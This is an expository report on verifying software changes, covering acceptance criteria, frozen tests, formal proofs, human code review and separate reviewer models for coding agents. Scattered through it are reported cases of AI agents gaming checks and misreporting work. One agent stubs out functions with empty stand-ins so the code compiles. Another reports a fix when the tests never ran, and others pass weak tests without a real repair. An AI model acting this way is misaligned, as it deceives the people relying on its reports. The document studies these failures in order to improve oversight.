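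Other counts are similar. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed 34 incidents involving industrial control systems and attributed 44% of them primarily to inadequate specification, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) carried that analysis over unchanged from 1995. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop examined 55 incidents, mostly in aerospace, and judged that extra code could have averted 40% of them. All 55 involved software that could, with hindsight, have been programmed differently, so the percentage doesn't generalise to all software.

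More careful drafting would prevent some of this. In *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues list questions to ask about any specification, including whether it covers values outside the expected range and what the software should do if an expected input never arrives. The second question would have led the shop's manager to the unanswered refund request. Asking early also takes less work because, as Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova note, a team that finds a missing requirement in a review only has to write it down, but after release it must write the code as well.

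But nobody can list every requirement beforehand. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, found that missing or incomplete requirements caused 46 of 218 problems with flight software in the testing of two Mars rovers, and 11 of 44 critical problems on seven spacecraft already in flight. In one of those 11, debris had blinded a spacecraft so that it struggled to determine its position. Prokop doubts that longer specifications would solve this, citing F-22 fighters whose software failed at the International Date Line in 2007. A realistic test flight would have been more likely to reveal the problem than a more careful requirements writer, even though a requirement to allow for the date line seems obvious now.

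The criteria should set the minimum an assessor checks, and the assessor should also be free to report anything else that looks wrong. If the criteria don't settle a question, the assessor should ask whoever requested the change, because an assessor who guesses the answer is adding a requirement that no one else has checked.

Assessors can also misunderstand a sound requirement. Lutz and Mikulski describe a tester who reported a fault because a counter did not return to zero after a reset. The software was correct, because the channel was designed to show the highest value the counter had reached. They advise teams not to dismiss such false alarms, because behaviour that surprises a tester may later surprise a user. Clarifying the document is often enough to fix the problem.

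### Who writes the criteria and who may change them

NASA divides responsibility for acceptance criteria among several people. *SWE-034*, a rule in its software engineering handbook, requires the project manager to define and document the criteria. Early in the project, the lead engineer works them out with the customer and the development team, including an acceptable range and relative importance for each. Software assurance staff, who check quality, confirm that the criteria exist and judge whether they are reasonable. NASA also expects these staff to analyse whether the underlying requirements are the "best set" the project can define.

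So the developers help write the standard for their own work, but other people have to agree to it. This seems sensible for smaller projects too. The shop's manager knows what cancelling is for, while an author who has read the existing code is more likely to discover that the shop marks vouchers as used. A coding agent can draft a dozen criteria in seconds, and many will be good.

The danger is that the author's draft becomes the standard by default. An agent that drafts criteria after finishing the cancellation feature will tend to describe what it built, so it would write five criteria that its code meets and leave out vouchers. Drafting the criteria before starting work is better, but it does not correct a misunderstanding. If the agent in the free-delivery example had written "a basket of €50 or more before vouchers", every later assessor would have confirmed that the code was correct.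 Even an honest author may prefer criteria that are easy to meet. Knight Capital's annual certificate stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, which shows how small a change of wording can weaken a standard without anyone noticing.

There seems to be little direct evidence on how often authors weaken their own criteria, but guarding against it takes little effort. Before the work starts, the person who wants the change can read a one-page list of criteria, strike out what is wrong and add what is missing. If no such person is available, a separate agent can agree on the list with the builder in advance. Someone other than the author can turn the most important criteria into tests.

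Criteria must sometimes change after work begins, because people learn things while building. NASA has its teams review criteria as their understanding of the system grows. A change to a criterion is suspicious when it comes just after the code has failed it. The author may have a good reason, such as discovering that the payment company can't refund an expired card, but should have to present that reason to the person who asked for the code change.

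Under NASA's procedure, if a finished product still departs from its requirements or acceptance criteria, the team negotiates with the customer over whether to accept the departure or fix it. Neither the criterion nor the verdict changes. The shop's manager might well decide to launch the cancellation feature before the holidays and restore vouchers by hand until January. The record would then show that the voucher criterion was not met and that the manager accepted this, which is more useful to the next programmer than a record with the criterion removed.

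## Tests and proofs the author does not control

Once a criterion states a situation, an action and an expected result, a programmer can usually turn it into an automated test. The author's explanations have no effect on whether the test passes. But a coding agent often writes the test along with the code.

*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of an agent's own test missing a bug. A function fails only when it receives an empty list. The agent overlooks this, repairs the function for non-empty lists, and tests it with one of those. The test passes, so the agent wrongly concludes that it has fixed the bug.

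Fixing a real bug in Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, required making a function raise an error if one of its inputs had the wrong type. An agent's first patch skipped the check when the input was empty, so an empty list raised no error. A second agent, which had not seen the patch, had written a test that caught this. The first agent then corrected its condition, and the patch passed.

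### Freezing the test before the repair

ExecCritic, the system that produced this result, separates the two jobs as follows:

1. A test agent receives the description of the bug and the old code. It writes a test, the command that runs it, and a short statement of the behaviour it checks.
2. A control program runs the test on the old code, where it must fail because the bug is still there. The test agent has up to five attempts to produce such a test.
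3. The control program freezes the test, so that nobody can change it during the repair.
4. A repair agent, which has the same description and old code, writes a patch. It may change only the program's source, and it sees the test's output but not the test itself.
5. If the patch fails, the repair agent can revise it up to five times. A pass ends the work at once. The agent may also submit a failing patch if it believes the test is wrong.

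ExecCritic gives the two agents different information and separate control, but both can be the same model working in separate contexts. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the agents can still misread the bug report in the same way.

Requiring the test to fail on the old code excludes tests that would have passed without any repair, but it doesn't establish that the test is right. Suppose the online shop's old code charges everyone €5 for delivery, and a test agent wrongly applies the new €50 threshold for free delivery to the price before the voucher. It writes a test that requires free delivery for a €55 basket with a 10% voucher. The test fails on the old code, as required, so the control program freezes it. If a repair agent then writes correct code, that code will fail the test, and the agent may break it in order to pass.

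### Poor tests made the repairs worse

Tao and colleagues measured how often this arrangement helped on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. A final patch counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's hidden tests. The repair agent was Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, in its original form and after extra training for this role. In the table, a test is sound if it failed on the old code and passed on the repair the project adopted.

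| Who wrote the tests | Tasks with a sound test | Tasks resolved, original repair agent | Tasks resolved, trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate tests | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| The original Qwen model | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Qwen trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The projects' own contributors (the benchmark's official tests) | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

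With tests from the original Qwen model, both versions of the repair agent resolved almost four percentage points fewer tasks than with no separate tests, even though the separation was exactly as strict as with the better tests. The repair agent could submit a patch that failed the tests, but this did not protect it enough, perhaps because it is hard to tell from a test's output alone that the test is wrong. A team that has a separate agent write the tests without checking their quality could end up with worse code than the author would have produced alone.

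Training both agents raised the share of resolved tasks from 61.2% to 72.6%. The repair agent improved by 7.1 points without separate tests, and adding the tests contributed the other 4.3. The full system also used more computation to write tests and make revisions, and Tao and colleagues did not give the original agent an equal amount for its own checks. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra computation rather than from having a separate agent write the tests.

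The same applies to their experiment with GPT-5.6 in both roles, where separate tests raised the share of resolved tasks from 81.5% to 85.7%. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection, separate tests raised the share only from 61.6% to 62.3%, although feedback from the benchmark's own tests raised it to 73.4%. A typical problem in that collection has three official tests of the repaired behaviour, compared with one in SWE-bench Verified. Tao and colleagues suggest that a generated test aimed at one behaviour leaves the others unchecked.

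These comparisons varied who wrote the tests but not whether the repair agent could edit them, so they don't show how much freezing the tests contributed. A disadvantage of freezing is that a wrong test stays wrong. Some other systems let the tests change during the repair, which can correct a bad test but also lets the standard change while the author is trying to meet it.

A team can evaluate its test-writing agent on old bugs with known correct fixes. The bugs should come from the team's own kind of code, because an agent's performance can vary widely between languages. The trained Qwen test agent, whose test-writing training used only Python, wrote sound tests for 66.7% of Rust problems and 2.4% of Java problems.

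### Developers who could not run their code

Cleanroom, a method developed in the early 1980s at IBM's Federal Systems Division, did not let developers run their own programs. They had to find mistakes by reading the code, inspecting it as a group and arguing mathematically that it was correct. Independent testers then ran the programs on randomly chosen inputs that imitated real use.

Selby, Basili and Baker (1985), in *CLEANROOM Software Development*, compared this method with a conventional one in a course at the University of Maryland. Fifteen teams, nearly all of three students, had six weeks to write an electronic mail system of roughly 1,200 lines. Ten teams used Cleanroom in 1982, and five used the conventional method in 1983. The students averaged 1.6 years of professional experience.

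Selby tested every team's program at each milestone and told the team which tests had failed. To choose realistic tests, he asked 11 experienced users of the university's mail system how often they used each function. Each final program went through 50 random sessions. The researchers also scored how completely each program provided 16 required functions.

| Average result | Cleanroom teams | Conventional teams | Chance of so large a gap if the methods were equal |
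|---|---|---|---|
| Required functions provided | 82.5% | 60.0% | 8.8% |
| Tests passed, ignoring repeats of a failure | 92.5% | 80.8% | 5.5% |
| Tests passed, counting every failure | 78.7% | 59.2% | 13.4% |

The differences are large but statistically weak, and they depend partly on one conventional "team" of a single experienced programmer. Without that team, the chances in the last column rise to between about 13% and 29%. The researchers scored the required functions subjectively, and they would have known which group they were assessing because the two groups took the course in different years.

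Both groups in this experiment had independent testing. They differed in whether the developers could also run the code themselves. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether independent testing works, since measuring its effect would have required some teams without it.

If the difference is real, it raises a question about how authors should check their own code. The conventional teams reported spending 52% of their checking time testing the program's functions and 39% reviewing the code. Selby and colleagues suggest that these teams focused on what a tester would see and sometimes left out whole classes of functions, while reading the code drew more attention to the requirements. That would support Humphrey's methodical reviews, but it is a poor reason to forbid authors from running their code, since running it now takes little time or effort and a team can require both reviews and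 test runs.

### What a pass establishes

Even a good test by an independent author can pass a wrong change. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes another Django bug where this happened. Programs often hold text briefly before displaying it, and calling "flush" sends it out at once. Django wrapped the output of its commands in an object that ignored calls to flush, and the task was to make the object pass them on.

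The project's official test wrote some text, flushed it, wrote some more, and then checked whether a flush had reached the underlying output at any point. A Qwen model's patch passed this test by triggering a flush after every write, without fixing the flush command itself. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes before giving the command, the patch failed. It also crashed on outputs that could accept text but had no flush function, although these outputs had worked before the patch.

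Nobody had tampered with this test, and Qwen had not written it. It failed on the old code and passed on Django's own correct repair, so it would have counted as sound in the ExecCritic experiment. But it also passed on this wrong repair. A reviewer who read the test could have asked which line was supposed to cause the flush.

A code change can also stop the tests from running. In another of Gao's cases, an agent broke the Django function that launches commands. The test runner used the same function, so it crashed before reaching either of the two requested sets of tests. The agent still reported a fix. When Gao used the original function only to start the tests, they ran and failed. Locking the test files would not have prevented the crash, because the test runner depended on code the agent had changed. The assessor should record such a crash as "not shown" in a table of criteria, and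 should confirm that a test ran before counting its result.

Gao also studied how models interpret the results they receive. In one experiment, two models saw records of 16 checks and had to give a verdict, state the facts and say what the check covered. They gave 122 usable verdicts out of 128, all correct. But 16 of those answers misreported facts and another 11 claimed more than the evidence allowed, which grading only the verdicts would have missed. In the flush case, the official test passed, but saying "flushing now works" would claim more than the test showed.

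Running more of a project's existing tests catches some of these faults. Two models made the same change to the function that retrieves warnings in pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. Their patch passed the two tests available to them, but a general request for any warning no longer found warnings of more specific types. The project's wider set of tests exposed this immediately.

Gao chose these cases because they showed how a pass can mislead, so we can't use them to estimate how often it does. The main repair experiments covered 31 tasks and two fairly small models. Stronger models may make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the same patch would still pass the flush test whoever wrote it.

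### Judging a million new lines by old tests

Tests that existed before the change have an advantage over new ones because the author can't have fitted them to the code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an unusually large use of such tests. Sumner created Bun, which runs programs written in JavaScript and related languages. In May 2026 he had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that his team had been fixing one at a time. The original had 535,496 lines, and the translation took 11 days, with up to about 64 copies of Claude working at once.

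Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they did not depend on the language Bun was written in. The same tests could be used on both the original and the translation. On one Linux system, the 60,624 tests included nearly 1.4 million checks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 within two days. Sumner merged the translation once every test passed on all six platforms. Nobody had skipped or deleted any tests, and he confirmed by hand that they were running.

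He had reason to be careful. Earlier in the project, he had asked Claude to get all the parts to compile, and Claude had done so partly by replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. An agent that meets a measurable target this way could also remove a failing test.

The translation still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One came from a line that checked a condition and also did some necessary work. In Zig the line always ran. The Rust equivalent ran only in the version developers use for finding bugs, so the released version skipped that work and some web pages no longer updated properly during development. Another fault came from a placeholder that Claude had left for a later stage. The placeholder reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that limit.

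Nineteen faults is a small number for a program this large, although users may find more. But existing tests suit a translation unusually well, because the program mainly has to behave as it did before. They don't cover what a new feature is supposed to do. The shop's existing tests could show that the new cancellation feature had not broken the checkout, for instance, but not that cancelling an order restored the customer's voucher.

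Existing tests also have gaps. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs that anyone can reproduce in the last Zig version, so the old tests had missed them. Occasionally a test fails because the new code is better. One of Bun's tests fed it a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error, but the Rust version used less memory per level and read the file. Someone then has to decide whether the old expectation was a requirement or just a description of what the program used to do, and the author has an interest in the answer.

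Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, and he supervised the work that he then approved. He also read much of the code himself, and separate sessions of Claude reviewed the changes, so his account can't show how well the tests would have done alone. It does show that a passing result from more than a million checks can be strong evidence and still miss faults that users run into.

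### Proofs that a machine checks

Tests cover only the inputs someone tries, whereas a proof can cover every input of a given kind. In formal verification, someone writes a precise statement about a program, such as "no input can make it crash", and then a mathematical argument that the statement is true. A program called a proof checker rejects the argument if any step doesn't follow.

A proof checker removes the need to trust whoever wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. The checker is small enough for people to verify very thoroughly. When an author claims that a proof is finished, the checker either accepts the proof or rejects it, so nobody has to interpret the claim.

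Until recently, proving code correct took too much work for most projects. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

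The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Each library has one or more small test programs that serve as entry points for these inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 of these entry points, Claude proved that the program would finish normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own internal checks. Ordinary testing could try only a tiny fraction of those inputs.

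The proofs described in Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, average nearly 1.5 million lines per library. No person could review that much argument, and nobody needs to, because a proof checker verifies it. In the Bun translation, by contrast, reading the code still mattered because the tests could miss things.

People still have to review the statement being proved. The seL4 project warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The proofs for the 123 libraries apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor, RISC-V, running Linux, so they give no direct guarantee for most laptops, which use different processors. They also don't establish whether a library does its job. A library for reading images could turn every photograph upside down and still be proved never to crash.

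A property can also be specific and wrong. The online shop's manager might ask an agent to prove that the delivery code follows the €50 rule. If the agent wrongly states the rule as "delivery is free exactly when the basket is worth at least €50 before any voucher", it can write code that does this and prove the code correct for every possible basket. The checker will accept the proof. As with the wrong patch and its wrong test, the code and the property share the same error, but a proof looks like much stronger evidence than a passing test.

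The remedy is also similar to ExecCritic's. *Updates* (2026), a post about AI-written proofs, recommends keeping the statements in a separate folder and using software to confirm that each submitted proof establishes the original statement. Otherwise an agent that can't prove the statement might prove an easier one. The post also describes a public registry where human experts can sign off on the statements.

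The manager can sign off on the delivery rule fairly easily by reading one sentence and noticing the word "before". A requirement such as "handle a payment failure sensibly" is harder to sign off on because someone must first turn it into exact conditions. Proof therefore suits some requirements much better than others. The absence of crashes is easy to state for almost any program, which is partly why one project could prove it for 123 libraries. The right state for the customer, the warehouse and the accounts after a cancelled order depends on the shop, and only people who know the business can define it.

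## Review by another person

Tests and proofs can check only requirements that someone has stated precisely. For the rest, teams usually ask a colleague to review the change before it is merged. The reviewer's job has changed a good deal since the 1970s, and coding agents are changing it again.

### From inspection meetings to pull requests

In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described a formal procedure for inspecting designs and code. Reviewers prepared beforehand, then met the author in person and went through the material with a checklist. They gave the author a list of defects to fix. *Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) reports that inspections of one IBM system found 38 defects per thousand lines of code. Unit tests found eight per thousand lines, but they were run after the inspections and could find only the defects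 that remained.

Later experiments suggested that the meeting wasn't essential. Reviewers who never met in person still found many defects, and the number depended mostly on their expertise and little on the procedure. Review could therefore move online, where a colleague in another country could do it the next day.

*The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) describes code review in Gerrit, a tool that many large projects use. The author uploads a change, and reviewers read the edits and comment on them. The author replies or uploads a revision. Each reviewer gives the change a positive or negative score, with a larger number showing more confidence. A verifier, either a separate person or a program, runs tests to confirm that the change does what its author claims and breaks nothing else. In the paper's example from the Qt project,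 the verifier was a program. Gerrit merges the change once it has the scores that the team requires.

A modern reviewer can therefore do the whole job by reading. Developers at Microsoft have complained that reviews often dwell on minor logic errors instead of deeper design questions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that reviewers of AI-written changes also frequently comment on documentation, style, testing and security. Researchers seem to have measured very little about how often reviewers run the code or compare it with the original request. Gerrit's separate verifier checks the change against the author's claims rather than the original request.

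### When only the author approved

Some changes in Gerrit are approved only by their author. McIntosh and colleagues studied such changes in real projects and considered them essentially unreviewed, because an author who submits a change "already believes that the code is ready for integration".

They studied two releases of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and one release each of VTK, which draws three-dimensional graphics, and ITK, which analyses images. They treated each directory of code as a component and counted the defects developers fixed there in the six months after release. To separate self-approval from the absence of any review, they used only components in which every change had a recorded review. Only eight of VTK's 170 components qualified, so they left VTK out of this analysis.

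McIntosh and colleagues then used regression to estimate how the number of defects varied with self-approval among components that were otherwise alike, for example in size and number of earlier defects. For a typical component in Qt 5.0.0, the model predicted one defect when authors alone had approved 16% of its changes, and five when they alone had approved 84%. Five defects would put a component among roughly the worst 5% in that release. The researchers rounded every prediction up, so "five" may mean little more than four.

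Self-approval had no significant effect in Qt 5.1.0 or ITK, but in all three releases, components had more defects when more of their changes went in without a comment from a colleague. A second person's approval may be worth little if that person had nothing to say, although some changes are too simple to need discussion.

### Files that already had many defects

Krutauz and colleagues repeated and extended this study, using McIntosh's original Qt data and six releases of Google's Chrome browser. Their full model explained 62% of the variation in defects in Qt 5.0, and a model without review measures explained 61%. For Qt 5.1 the figures were 66% and 64%, and for Chrome the two models never differed by more than two percentage points.

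Self-approval was statistically significant in Qt 5.0 and in four of the six Chrome releases, but it always contributed far less than the number of people who had worked on the code. Many of the measures are correlated, so researchers have to leave some out. The two teams left out different ones, and this affected how important self-approval appeared. For Qt 5.0, the extended version had left out the number of earlier defects, while Krutauz and colleagues kept it, and the statistic for self-approval's contribution fell from 22 to 7. But earlier defects can't be the whole explanation, because the 2014 model also included them and still showed a link.

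Earlier defects matter because they can make self-approval correlate with later defects even if self-approval does no harm, which statisticians call confounding. For example, a program might have 100 troubled files, each with a 50% chance of a defect after release, and 100 quiet files, each with a 10% chance. Perhaps only one programmer still understands most of the troubled files and so approves their own changes to them.

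| Who approves most changes | Troubled files | Quiet files | Expected share with a later defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author alone | 80 | 20 | 42% |
| A colleague | 20 | 80 | 18% |

Self-approval appears to more than double the risk, but within each kind of file it makes no difference. The Chrome data has the same problem. In one release, 69.8% of the components with at least 36 reviews had a defect afterwards, compared with 18.3% of those with fewer than ten. Reviews presumably don't cause defects, but code that changes often gets more reviews and has more defects.

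Krutauz and colleagues built a Bayesian network, a diagram of which measures remain linked once the others are taken into account. In the combined data, later defects were directly linked only to earlier defects, size, and the number of people who had made only a few of the changes, and not to any review measure. Components with more self-approved changes also tended to have more earlier defects, as in the invented example.

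### Who tested it

In *A Study of the Quality-Impacting Practices of Modern Code Review*, Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues looked for the same effect in the software for a Sony smartphone, which had between 500 and 1,500 components. Self-approval didn't help their model predict which components would have defects. But each additional change tested only by its author was associated with about 2% higher odds of a defect in that component. The model controlled for component size and the amount of code changed, but the number of such changes may still partly reflect how often a component was changed.

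The researchers also interviewed 15 of the company's staff. One engineer defended self-testing, saying "I am the one who can test my commit properly". This was reasonable, because the component ran from the hardware up to the user's applications and few other people understood it. But four of the five teams that discussed self-testing admitted that the author's point of view could bias the result. Authors could confirm that the intended function worked, but were poor at trying uses they hadn't intended. Of 23 senior developers who later gave an opinion, 20 agreed that self-testing could be biased, though time pressure made it tempting.

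Self-approval may have looked harmless at Sony because Gerrit recorded only some of the reviewing. Many teams worked in the same office and discussed code in person, so colleagues could have thoroughly reviewed a change that only its author had approved in Gerrit.

A team can't use these studies to estimate how many defects a second approver would prevent. Reviewers do find defects, as Krutauz and colleagues accept, but authors usually fix those before release, so they aren't counted. If reviewers look hardest at risky code, careful review will also tend to occur where defects are common. And Chrome requires a review of every change, which leaves little unreviewed code for comparison. A team could get a better estimate by randomly choosing which low-risk changes need a second approver, then comparing the defects that users report. None of the three studies did this. The five extra defects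 in Qt 5.0.0 and the weak results elsewhere are therefore poor evidence about whether self-approval is harmful or safe.

### Who reviews an agent's changes

Coding agents make it harder to tell who the author of a change is and whether anyone else has looked at it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in fairly popular GitHub projects, then compared agents' changes with people's in projects that had both.

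| Recorded review | Agents' changes, all projects | Agents' changes, projects with both | People's changes, projects with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| A person took part | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

The last two columns show that people in the same projects took part in reviewing agents' and people's changes about equally often, although the first column suggests that people ignore agents' work. About 26% of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a failed check, compared with fewer than 2% of their comments on people's changes. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, so they may have missed maintainers who read the code without commenting.

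People still merge nearly all the changes that agents write. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, traced 29,585 agent pull requests, mostly from mid-2025, and found only 54 that an automated account had merged, 33 of them after a person had reviewed the change. But a person who merges a change hasn't necessarily examined it. About three-quarters of the changes made with OpenAI's tools were merged without a recorded review, while 90% of those made by GitHub's Copilot agent entered review. Much of this difference may come from the projects' own rules, because it partly reversed among projects that used both kinds of tool. The logs also don't show how thorough each review was.

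The person who gave the agent its task often merges the result. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) found that the submitter merged 77.51% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.63% of human ones. Since automated accounts merge so few pull requests, most of these submitters were presumably people using an agent. A colleague may still have approved the change before the submitter merged it. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that agent pull requests also come from a project's owners or members more often than human ones do, and these are the people most likely to have permission to merge.

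*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measures more directly whether a second person looked. In open-source projects for AI research, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of it. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor instead of by pull request, so a few prolific people probably account for it. For the contributors who submitted the most changes, the review rate fell below 30%. No reliable figure exists for how often the person who gave the task is the only reviewer, but this seems to happen most where one person produces the most code.

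Even a record of a second person's approval can mislead. Manji (2026, *Who Approved This?*) studied Bashi AI, a London start-up where Manji was the technical lead. From 3 October, each of the 263 changes that people or coding agents merged into the main version had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions personally and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which. Of the 71 changes, 57 also showed signs that an agent had helped write them.

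### More changes than people can read

Agents can increase the number of code changes much faster than a company can find reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company where AI came to write about 90% of pull requests. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

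If those figures share a baseline, people at the company were reviewing about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, or nearly 60% more each. The number that no person reviewed still grew about ninefold, from 11 to 99 for every 100 pull requests the company used to produce. Automated reviews covered about 84% of pull requests by the end, so many of the changes that no person reviewed did get an automated review.

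At this company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to merge after a person's first review than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. In open-source projects, however, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' changes were merged faster on average than people's, even though the changes from four of the five agents drew more comments. Small tasks and submitters who merge without waiting for a colleague may each explain some of that speed.

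Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracks 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes made by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human changes in the same projects fell over the same period, and agents' changes didn't get smaller. The paper attributes the trend to habit under a growing workload. Reviewers might also have learned which tasks an agent handles well, which would make approving more of its work sensible. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many of the approved changes were faulty.

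Using AI for some of the reading has not solved the problem of keeping up with reviews. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey with 2,590 respondents, 82% had used AI for review, but the results did not support the idea that this removes the difficulty. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that maintainers' overall workload rose after their projects adopted GitHub's automated reviewer. One likely reason is that people and bots then submitted more changes.

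### When a person's review made a difference

All these studies count reviews, comments, approvals or merges, and none measures what share of the faults in AI-written code people catch. The maintainers who worked with METR rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests, so experienced reviewers can find much to object to. But nobody had planted known faults in those changes, so the number the maintainers missed is unknown.

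Manji asked Bashi AI's two other engineers how they reviewed agents' work. One said they usually read a good part of a change but not every line. Review agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the review, and the engineer checked the agents' findings before posting it. On 14 October, one of the two engineers approved eight related pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of several hundred characters. The pull requests changed 1,325 lines in total, which would take over six hours to read at 200 lines an hour, the limit McIntosh and colleagues used to identify hasty reviews. The engineer may have started reading earlier, and it's impossible to tell from the record how closely they looked. Someone who reviews this way can correct an agent's false alarm, but is less likely to notice a fault the agent never mentioned.

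Both engineers thought review had been most useful when they compared the change with something outside it. One ran the tests for an agent-built change five times on their own computer, and one test failed three times, although the automated check had passed. The author fixed the fault before the merge. The other gave trying boundary values as an example, and said that review added little when they read only the edits, "like a model would".

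*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that an agent's approval is enough for most changes and that requiring more is wasteful. The engineers' answers partly support this, because a person who only rereads the edits may well add nothing to an agent's review. The answers also suggest that the person's time is better spent trying the change on real data or difficult cases, much as Willison asks authors to do. They come from only two engineers at one small company, so they can't establish how well this works elsewhere.

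A reviewer can also find a problem without stopping the change. The engineer who had run the tests five times approved two other agent-built changes on condition that somebody first fixed a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged the changes without the fix.

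## Review by a separate model

If a model has the requirements and a copy of the program to run, it can compare a change with something outside the change itself, as the engineers at Bashi AI can.

### The procedure

Suppose a coding agent reports that it has finished the online shop's cancellation feature. A separate review could go like this:

1. The team opens a new session and gives a reviewer model the six acceptance criteria, the change, and a running copy of the shop that includes it. The team withholds the agent's conversation and final report.
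2. The reviewer runs the existing tests itself instead of trusting output that the agent pasted.
3. The reviewer tries each criterion. For example, it places an order with a single-use voucher, cancels the order and tries the voucher again.
4. The reviewer marks each criterion as met, not met or not shown, and records what it ran and what happened. It lists any other faults separately.
5. The reviewer doesn't edit the code. The agent fixes the voucher fault, and another new session reviews the result.

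A reviewer that repairs the code becomes one of its authors, so nobody independent has judged the repair. The next review should also repeat the checks that passed earlier. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject quantities of zero or less but accepts −3. The first repair rejects −3 but still accepts zero. A later repair rejects both, but then an edit to a different function lets zero through again. A team that closed the complaint after the first successful check would miss the error's return.

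AI companies recommend parts of this procedure. Anthropic advises engineers to let an agent check its own work throughout a task, and describes a reviewer in a fresh context as one way to do the final check, so that the verdict is not "colored by the assumptions that produced the code". In the prompt in *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, OpenAI tells the reviewer that "another engineer" made the change. This probably has little effect, since Khullar and colleagues found that being told who wrote a piece of code hardly affected a model's ratings of it.

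A new session may not help much by itself either, since its results in Song's experiment were mixed. The written criteria and the running copy may matter more.

### Anthropic's three agents

In March 2026, Anthropic published an account by one of its engineers, Rajasekaran, of trying to have agents build whole applications without human help. Agents that graded their own work tended to praise it confidently even when a person could see it was mediocre. Rajasekaran therefore built a harness (the software that runs the models and passes work between them) with three separate roles, all running on Claude Opus 4.5.

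A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator wrote the code in stages called sprints, one feature at a time, and checked its own work before handing it over. An evaluator then used the application in a web browser as a user would, and tested its database and the connections between its parts.

Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on what "done" meant. For one sprint on a game level editor, they agreed on 27 criteria. The evaluator also graded the application's depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. The sprint failed if any grade fell below its minimum, so a high grade for visual design couldn't offset a failing one for functionality.

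Rajasekaran asked both this harness and a single agent to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable until Rajasekaran put characters into a game and tried to play it. Nothing responded to the controls, because the code defining the characters was not properly connected to the code running the game. The game in the harness's version worked, although a character could overlap with a platform and one wall was too high to jump. That version cost more than 20 times as much to build.

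This is one engineer's account of a few runs, and it can't show how much the evaluator contributed. The harness also had a planner and a far larger budget, and a single agent that spent as much on testing might have noticed that its characters didn't move. In an earlier trial with web pages, Rajasekaran had given the grading criteria to both the generator and the evaluator. The pages were better from the first attempt, before the evaluator had commented, so some of the benefit came from telling the generator the criteria.

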